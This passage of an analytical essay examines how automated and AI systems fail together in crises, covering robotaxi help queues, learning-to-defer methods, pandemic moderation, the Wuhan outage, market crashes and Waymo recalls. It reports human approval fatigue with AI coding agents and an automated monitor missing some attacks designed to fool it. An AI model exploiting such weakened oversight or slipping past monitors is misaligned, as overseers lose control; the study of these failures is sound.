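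That ratio means little unless we know how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven US self-driving companies, found that none of them would disclose this. The number of cars that could ask at once has probably grown. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counted about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, the company's busiest month there.

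A comfortable ratio of cars to agents can quickly become a bad one. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends about one request an hour, so the agents are busy two-thirds of the time.

Then the power fails, and each car can drive for only five minutes before it has to ask again. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send about 133 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 20. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then gets one answer every $800/20=40$ minutes and spends five of those minutes driving:

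$$\text{wait}=\frac{800}{20}-5=35\text{ minutes}$$

Only $20\times5=100$ cars are moving at any moment. The table shows what happens at other rates.

| Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars moving |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 1 minute | About 790 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 600 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 100 |

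The agents fall behind when each car asks for help more often than about once every 40 minutes, only one and a half times the normal rate of once an hour. If the requests come at random moments, then ten minutes after the power fails about 600 of the 800 cars are waiting for help. When the power comes back and the cars return to their normal rate, the agents need nearly an hour to clear the backlog.

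The example is optimistic in assuming that requests take no longer in a blackout. If confusion on the streets doubled the time per request, the wait would be 75 minutes and 50 cars would be moving. It is hard to say how closely this resembles the real blackout, because Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### Learning to defer

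A confidence threshold ignores the person who receives the case. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also estimate how likely that person is to get the case right. The system learns from past cases for which it has both the correct answer and a human's answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule for a case $x$ that arrives at time $t$. The system should defer when

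$$P_t(\text{human is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ P(\text{model's top answer is right}\mid x)$$

If the model is 75% likely to be right about an X-ray and a doctor is 85% likely, the doctor should get it. But the model should keep it if the doctor is tired and now only 70% likely to be right.

Most earlier methods leave out $t$ and treat people as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning.

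Their own system keeps track of whether the human's recent answers were right. As the human tires, it defers less. They tested it with simulated people:

| Task | Measure | Standard method | Tracks the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator with a sharp decline | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, the most accurate of three teams | Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | AUROC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
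| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | AUROC | 0.774 | 0.806 |

The accuracy curves for the photographs came from real annotators, and replaying their actual answers gave similar gains. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

They also assume that only the human changes. In a crisis, the model gets worse too, and its confidence may not fall to match. Suppose the model is 80% confident about a group of patients but is now right only 60% of the time, while an exhausted doctor is right 70% of the time. A system that relies on the model's confidence will leave those patients to the model, although the doctor would do better. Mou and colleagues themselves warn that handing more cases to the model as people tire can reduce oversight just when the model is making mistakes.

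The rule also has no limit on how many cases people receive. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert is better than the model and all the other experts, the best assignment without a workload limit sends that expert every case. In their system, one model predicts the outcome, a second predicts how likely each expert is to be right, and a program then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every expert within a daily capacity. The operator can change the capacities without retraining the system, for example when half the team is off sick. In simulated fraud reviews with nine analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

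*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for human fatigue as well as limiting workload. Each deferred case adds to the reviewer's workload, and the reviewer's accuracy improves during a warm-up period and then declines. The system can therefore save a fresh reviewer for the hard cases. The paper mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with 50 on a typical day.

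A workload limit protects the staff but sends the extra cases back to the model. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases a day, a crisis raised deferrals from 200 to 600. A limit of 200 would return 400 of them to a model that gets half of them wrong. Training the model and the deferral rule together can make this worse, because the model may learn little about the cases it would normally hand over. Alves and colleagues advise against joint training because the model then performs worst on the cases it would have to decide if people became unavailable.

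*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of experts and their reliability to change while the system is running. But its main guarantee is about the long run. The limit on the average shortfall per case shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. The guarantee also assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays fixed, which would be false under a concept shift.

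### When the reviewers went home

Facebook and YouTube normally used software to find posts that might break their rules and people to check many of them. When Covid arrived in March 2020, both companies sent reviewers home. This drop in the supply of human review was enough to make the system fail, whether or not demand rose.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let its software remove videos without human review, which would take down more harmless ones. The alternative was to remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos up. The table combines figures from this source with those in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*.

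| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

YouTube had expected more mistakes, so it put extra staff on appeals and mostly stopped issuing strikes against channels for videos that no person had reviewed. With a small staff, it was reasonable to check disputed removals instead of every removal. But people appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so it's unclear from the appeals how many of the rest were mistakes. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views, and their owners may not have bothered to appeal.

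Facebook's results depended on the type of content. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reported that action against hate speech rose from 9.6 million pieces to 22.5 million because of better automation. Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and the number it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 (Gizmodo, 2020). The missing reviewers may not explain the whole drop, since the number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019.

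Facebook could not always offer appeals, and Instagram, which it owns, offered none in the second quarter. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content in the first quarter and restored 690. In the second, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. A monitor that counted restored posts as errors would have shown the error rate falling by almost 90%, when the main change was that users could no longer appeal.

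The reviewers had also provided measurements. Rosen wrote that Facebook couldn't calculate how common violent or sexual content was that quarter, because it had prioritized removing harmful content. A company that loses its reviewers in a crisis can therefore also lose the outcome data it needs to check how well the software works without them.

### Approving without looking

Overloaded reviewers can keep up by giving each request less attention. In the robotaxi example, agents could answer 240 requests a minute if they spent five seconds on each instead of a minute. That would clear the queue, but asking for human help would lose most of its value.

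The best recent evidence on how people handle frequent requests comes from AI coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do object when the question is broader and comes less often.

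Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also testing people against its own product. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain by the setting alone.

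*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied months of real work by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In a separate comparison of each reviewer's earlier and later work, the typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer backlogs and inspected each submission less. Reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved enough to justify less scrutiny, which the study could not rule out because it did not measure code quality directly.

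Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them, where users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80, the user saw a prompt that gave too little information to judge, such as a request to run a script with no description of what it would do.

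People who approve an AI agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. One person can supervise one AI agent this way, but it would be much harder for a remote human operator with 43 cars.

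### Ways to shorten the queue

**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It can change which cars wait, but it doesn't get more cars moving. Suppose one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking an emergency route, and the agents answer those within a minute. The average wait is still 35 minutes, so the other nine wait about 39. Those extra four minutes are worth it to clear the way for an ambulance. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a triage system. Triage can also give priority to robotaxis that are blocking others, as Walker Smith suggests.

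It is hard to tell which requests are urgent. A car can detect that it has stopped in a traffic lane, but it may not detect that a fire engine needs the street. When the city's calls take almost an hour to get through, that information arrives too late to help prioritize the requests.

**Pooled answers** let one person respond to many systems that need the same information. If 300 cars request help because the signals may be out, one person can check with the power company and answer all of them. Waymo has since added a way to mark a blackout area. Each car still needs its own answer about whether it can enter a particular intersection. In the invented queue, pooling half of the requests would cut the wait only from 35 minutes to 30, and eliminating the queue would require pooling about 87% of them.

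Pooling also makes mistakes bigger. Senator Markey's office describes a case in which an agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car illegally passed a stopped school bus. The same kind of error in a pooled answer could misdirect hundreds of cars. In a hospital, a pooled answer would be a single instruction for treating every patient whose chart fits a certain pattern. That would save a lot of time if a laboratory had confirmed the new disease, but it could be disastrous if the diagnosis were a guess.

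**Surge staff** would have to be numerous and ready. The invented company needs 134 agents to keep up with its cars, nearly seven times its normal 20, and it has about ten minutes before most of the fleet is waiting. People who are asleep or untrained can't help in that time. Borrowing agents from other cities works if the crisis is local, and agents spread over several countries are less likely to be caught in the same blackout as the cars. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas, though Markey's office criticizes this for reasons that include slower connections. But a pandemic can cause staff shortages everywhere, and a cyberattack or a national blackout could leave no unaffected city to borrow from.

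AI reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did equally well late in a session. It stopped 800 commands that the human approved and missed only 6 that the human caught. This is strong evidence that the human check added little when there were many routine approvals. In a separate test with attacks designed to fool it, auto mode missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

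None of those tests examined the reviewer under crisis conditions. The reviewer could share the errors of the system it checks, as models in an ensemble can share each other's errors. It may also hand decisions back to people. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That is a sensible safeguard for one user, but if an emergency made ordinary actions look risky, many users could start getting prompts again at the same time.

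The robotaxi queue is just as sensitive. If an AI reviewer settled 90% of requests immediately, each car would drive for 50 minutes between requests that needed a human, and no queue would form. If the blackout made the reviewer send 20% of requests to humans instead of 10%, cars would wait 15 minutes for each human answer, and 300 of the 800 would be standing still.

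## When many systems stop together

A robotaxi that gets no answer from a remote agent usually stays where it is. For one car on a quiet road this is fairly safe, because other drivers go around it. The car's *safety case*, its developer's argument that it is safe enough to use, can therefore assume that other traffic will keep moving. That assumption fails when one fault stops hundreds of cars.

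### One stopped car and a thousand

Suppose a city has 5,000 stretches of road with two lanes each, and a stopped car blocks one lane of one stretch. If $n$ cars stop in random places, the expected number of stretches with both lanes blocked is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2\times 9{,}999}$$

A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each stopped for ten minutes a day at random times, has about seven stopped at any moment. The expected number of fully blocked stretches of road is then 0.002. That number rises to 0.5 if a shared fault stops 100 cars, and to 50 if the fault stops all 1,000. Ten times as many stopped cars therefore block about a hundred times as many stretches. Crews that can move 20 cars an hour would clear seven cars in about 20 minutes, but would need 50 hours to clear 1,000.

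Let $a$ be the expected harm if a system keeps acting in a doubtful situation, and $s(n)$ the expected harm per system if $n$ of them stop. A developer who tests one car checks that $s(1)<a$, but for a fleet, $s(n)<a$ must hold for every number of cars $n$ that a shared fault could stop together.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began getting reports at 8:57 PM that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

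The police blamed a system failure, so the Wuhan incident shows what a mass stop does to a city, but it isn't evidence that the uncertainty estimates of 100 cars rose at the same moment.

The car doors still opened, but some passengers didn't dare get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that a few stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes several rear-end collisions by drivers who couldn't avoid the stopped cars.

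How quickly passengers got help depended on luck. One reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button. Another, quoted in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), pressed it repeatedly and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 phone calls to get through.

Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). According to the most specific account, which is unofficial and appears in the first of the two 凤凰网 articles, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. This fits the network fault that customer service reported to the passenger who got through. If the account is right, the cars' perception systems may have been working normally.

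In April, China stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Officials also told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. (Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension, The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted.)

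The review ended in late June and China gradually resumed issuing permits, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported. By August, Baidu's cars were back in three outer districts of Wuhan. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

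The freeze kept $n$ from growing for a few months. It did not by itself change how the existing cars stop. Two of Baidu's competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally.

### What should count as a safe stop

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3, the car may rely on a human to take over, but at level 4, which is what robotaxi companies say they operate, it has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

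The standard leaves open how good that condition has to be. Pulling off the road and stopping in the lane can both qualify. Walker Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum requirement. In his view, a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. This would be a serious problem for robotaxi companies, because level 3 requires someone ready to drive and their cars have no one in the driver's seat.

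A floor would need exceptions for cases such as a car with failed steering or blinded cameras, which may have no better option than stopping where it is. But if a car is only waiting for a message, its cameras and steering still work, so it could usually reach a side street first. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard made a similar distinction in June. It required the car's own system to choose a reasonable course of action when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the 凤凰网 article. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the finished standard covers levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on July 1, 2027.

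Even a good floor applies to each car separately. If 1,000 robotaxis try to pull over and the curb has 300 free places, 700 of them will still block traffic.

### When automated traders paused

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published that September.

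At 2:32 PM, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

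A five-second halt steadied the futures market, but individual shares kept falling. Many of the automated systems that normally offer to buy and sell shares had paused because prices had moved beyond their preset limits. Each pause was sensible, since the firms needed to check whether their data were wrong, whether they had taken on too much risk, and whether the exchanges might later cancel the trades. Some firms then came back with worse prices, and others withdrew completely. A few switched to manual trading and couldn't keep up with the volume.

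Some shares had almost no real buyers left, so orders to sell at any price matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

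A preset price limit is a very simple out-of-distribution detector, and that afternoon the limits correctly flagged abnormal conditions. The harm came from the response, because stopping trading was safe for a firm only as long as other firms kept trading.

AI could make such a withdrawal faster. In *AI financial crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann describe how a bank facing a shock chooses whether to stay or run. If the shock looks small, staying is profitable and steadies the market. If it looks large, whoever leaves first loses least, and an AI system can leave very quickly. They expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they used to take. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and react to stress in the same way. Both are arguments about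 what might happen rather than measurements of AI systems in a crash.

### What people lose when a service abstains

A robotaxi that stops gets in people's way, but when a service that gives advice or moves money stops, the harm is that people lose something they had planned to use.

On June 1, 2018, a switch in one of Visa's European data centers partly failed. Visa told a committee of the UK Parliament that about 5.2 million of 51.2 million card payments failed over the next ten hours. No AI was involved, but for a shopper a declined card has the same effect as an AI system that abstains. If only one shopper's card fails, that shopper can borrow from a friend or find a cash machine, but when millions of cards are unreliable, the friend's card may not work either and the cash machine has a queue.

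Medical advice works similarly. Suppose 10,000 people a day use a symptom checker, and 300 of them need urgent care. In an epidemic the checker gets worse and sends only 210 of the 300 to the hospital, along with 485 people who don't need to go. Its drift monitor raises an alarm and the operator switches it off. Now suppose that, left to themselves, half of the 300 go to the hospital, and so do a tenth of the other 9,700:

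| | Urgent patients who go | Others who go |
|---|---|---|
| Checker stays on | 210 | 485 |
| Checker is off | 150 | 970 |

Switching it off is worse on both counts, even though the alarm was correct. The second row might look much better if everyone could reach a nurse by phone. A single user who gets no answer from the checker probably can. But a nurse line with 20 nurses on duty at all hours, each taking six calls an hour, can handle only 2,880 of the 10,000 in a day.

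### Ways to avoid a complete stop

With **partial service**, a system keeps doing whatever is still safe. A robotaxi could finish its trip slowly and accept no new passengers. A card terminal could accept small payments without checking the account and settle them later. If a million people each spend $20 this way and 2% of the payments can't be collected, the loss is $400,000, which may be acceptable if it lets everyone buy food.

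Partial service must not depend on whatever failed. A robotaxi that needs the cloud to find a side street, for example, can't find one when the cloud is down. The changeover to partial service also has to work. At Visa, the backup didn't take over as it should have because the main switch had failed only partly. The model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases it should keep handling. In the earlier example of a crisis, a quarter of its most confident answers were wrong. Operators would do better to decide in advance to keep the tasks that do little harm when they go wrong.

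**Staggered fallback** spreads the stops over time. Suppose 100 robotaxis lose their connection, and each waits a random time of up to 30 minutes before it stops. If the connection returns after ten minutes, about 33 will have stopped, and the expected number of fully blocked stretches falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the outage lasts an hour, all 100 stop anyway. Some cars also keep driving for up to half an hour in a state that their designers considered a reason to stop. That may be acceptable when a car has lost its connection, but it is hardly acceptable when a brake sensor has failed.

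**Varied thresholds** are meant to prevent everyone from leaving at the same point. Take ten trading firms that all pause when prices have fallen by 6.5%. A 5% fall stops none of them and a 7% fall stops all ten. Now give them different limits, at 2%, 3% and so on up to 11%. The result depends on how much further prices fall each time a firm pauses:

| Extra fall per pause | Firms paused after a 5% fall | Firms paused after a 7% fall |
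|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 points | 7 | 10 |
| 1 point | 10 | 10 |

Variety keeps three firms trading through the larger shock if each pause does little damage. But if each pause does a lot of damage, the most cautious firms set off the rest, and a 5% fall stops every firm when it would have stopped none without the variety. This is close to the cascade in Christiano's essay, where the first failures push other systems outside their normal conditions. Variety also has a drawback on ordinary days, because some firms have to use limits they think are too tight or too loose.

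**Manual capacity in reserve** doesn't depend on any of the failed software, but it is expensive and needs practice. The invented nurse line would need about 70 nurses on duty to answer everyone, and on most days 50 of them would have nothing to do. The traders who went back to manual trading in 2010 had too little reserve capacity. Walker Smith points to a US advisory committee, since disbanded, that recommended "break-the-glass plans" in 2024. The committee also wanted officials to consider the loss of skills and workers that an evacuation might need.

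Without such a reserve, whoever is nearby has to do the work. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, complained at a hearing in March that police and other responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, Gioino reported.

### Acting wrongly in unison

Partial service, staggered fallback and varied thresholds all keep some systems running when they may be faulty, which can be worse than stopping them. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending unintended orders. According to the SEC, the software made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An automatic pause in the first minute would have prevented most of that loss. The selling program of May 2010 also did its damage by continuing to sell.

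The same argument applies to cars. A hundred robotaxis stuck in traffic could delay people for hours, but that is less harmful than all of them making the same wrong turn into oncoming traffic, which could kill people. There is good reason to prefer the mass stop if a shared error seems likely, perhaps because the whole fleet received a bad software update that morning.

Mistakes made by acting are also harder to undo than mistakes made by stopping. The operator can restart a stopped fleet but can't reverse a wrong dose or a collision. This advantage of stopping shrinks the longer the stop lasts. A five-second pause in trading gave buyers a chance to return, but a car stopped on an overpass for two hours could have been hit by another driver at any point in that time. A patient in an ambulance may not be able to wait even ten minutes.

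Whether a car should stop at once or first get out of the way therefore depends on what has failed. If it has lost only its connection, it can still drive as well as before, and it should get out of the way before stopping. If the fault may be in the driving software, and the whole fleet runs the same software, stopping at once is probably right, but the city then needs a way to move the cars.

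## Emergencies declared from outside

Keeping robotaxis out of a street is easier than removing them after they have stopped there. But someone has to know about the emergency early enough and have a way to warn the cars. The warning can come from a single car, the company monitoring its whole fleet, or a public authority.

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars encountered their first dark traffic signals about five hours before their requests for help surged. According to Smart Cities Dive, a significant outage began at the power company, PG&E, at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. The cars had the earliest evidence, but a single dark signal looks the same whether a fuse has blown or a substation is on fire. PG&E knew about the outage almost four hours before the surge but could not redirect the cars.

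### What the operator can see

In January 2026, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its staff now get an alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. It said staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so those cars send fewer requests for help.

The alert is a drift monitor on the rate of deferral. It needs no information about what any camera saw. If each of the invented company's 800 cars asks about a dark signal once every 20 days, the fleet sends fewer than two such requests an hour. If the requests are independent, eight or more in one hour would happen by chance only about once in four months. In a blackout, 100 cars that each ask once an hour would send eight requests in about five minutes. No single car's requests would show the increase, because each car would have asked only once.

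Real requests aren't independent. One broken signal outside a stadium could produce eight requests, so the company would do better to count intersections rather than requests. It could also count every dark signal the cars detect, whether or not they send a request. On the day of the blackout, that might have triggered the alert hours earlier.

Marking a region works by changing what a car expects. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and a car's cameras correctly report every dark signal but also report 0.5% of working signals as dark. When the cameras report a dark signal, the chance that it really is dark is

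$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.005}\approx17\%$$

There is good reason for the car to check with a person. In a marked region where 80% of signals are dark, the same calculation gives 99.9%, so the car can treat the intersection as a four-way stop without checking.

The mark is dangerous if it stays in place after the power returns. The true chance is then 17% again, but the car still acts on 99.9%, so it may drive through a working red light that its cameras missed. Marking the region also weakens the alert, because the cars then send fewer requests and a drop in requests no longer shows that the outage is over. This is another reason to count dark signals directly.

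### Orders from a public authority

Since July 1, 2026, California officials have been able to order robotaxis out of an area. The text of the law on FindLaw, a legal reference site, sets out the procedure:

1. An official who wants to use the system notifies the company, which has 30 business days to provide the necessary information.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies a location and says how long the cars should stay away.
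3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The official can extend the order if necessary.

Companies must also answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a device in each car. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. During the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call included 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

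The two-minute limit applies only to sending the direction, so clearing the streets takes longer. A car at the center of a zone one mile across has half a mile to drive, which takes another two minutes at 15 mph, or ten at 3 mph in a traffic jam. A car waiting for a remote agent may not leave at all. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency revised its draft definitions after commenters complained that the draft went beyond the law.

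The rules give the DMV ways to punish a company that doesn't comply. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also limit the number of cars, their hours, or the places and types of road where they operate.

Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Officials may not have been able to use an emergency order to prevent this, because the law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" and the fireworks happen every year. The mayor raised the problem with the state afterward (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

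Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders, with licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan can specify whom to call and how to move a car, but someone still has to recognize the emergency and start using the plan. In July, federal regulators told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

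### Orders that the cars did not follow

An order works only if the cars carry it out. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

One recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. In the incident that prompted it, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something temporarily blocked the officer, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6. The ability to follow manual directions matters most when traffic signals fail. During the San Francisco blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand, according to Waymo's own account.

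Waymos had shown a similar weakness around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went off. In November 2026, federal investigators began checking whether the software fix had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. A row of cones is also an order from an authority, and Waymo's cars had trouble with such closures for months:

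- **May 18:** Waymos drove into active construction zones.
- **June 17:** Waymo filed a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or failed to recognize the construction zone.
- **October 1 to November 6:** Eight more incidents involved closed lanes.
- **November 6:** Waymo updated its software to reduce the problem.
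- **November 9:** Three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.
- **November 11:** California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

The ban also followed an incident in which a Waymo seemed to try to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the US. It had been using them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a permanent fix when it filed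 the recall.

If a car doesn't recognize a closure, its uncertainty estimate is unlikely to make it request help. The company can enforce the freeway ban by no longer planning routes on freeways, so the car doesn't have to recognize anything. The same is true of an electronic order to leave an area. But a police officer who has just arrived at a crash will often signal with a raised hand, which the car does have to recognize.

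### Trading halts that follow a fixed rule

Stock markets have a third arrangement, in which the authority sets a rule in advance and prices trigger it automatically. In the United States, all stock trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The crash of May 2010 was too small to trigger the rule in force at the time.

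The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 AM | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 AM | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 AM | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 PM | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts may still have helped, since prices might have fallen further without them, and the market never reached the 13% limit. A working group of market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group included the exchanges that run the system, and four halts in ten days of the same crisis are a small sample.

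The main worry about circuit breakers is that people will sell faster as prices approach the limit, because they don't want to be stuck if trading halts. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In the theoretical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), prices become more volatile as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

China's experience in January 2016 fits that account. Its rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market reached the first limit within minutes of opening and the second within a few minutes of resuming. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. The limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with at least six in the US, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. However, bad economic news was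 also pushing Chinese prices down, so we can't tell from this episode how much selling the rule caused.

People may react to an expected restriction, unlike robotaxis, which don't rush into a street that an official may soon close. If borrowers learned that lenders would freeze automated approvals once unemployment passed a certain level, many might apply before it did.

### How each source can fail

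| | Single system | Operator | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
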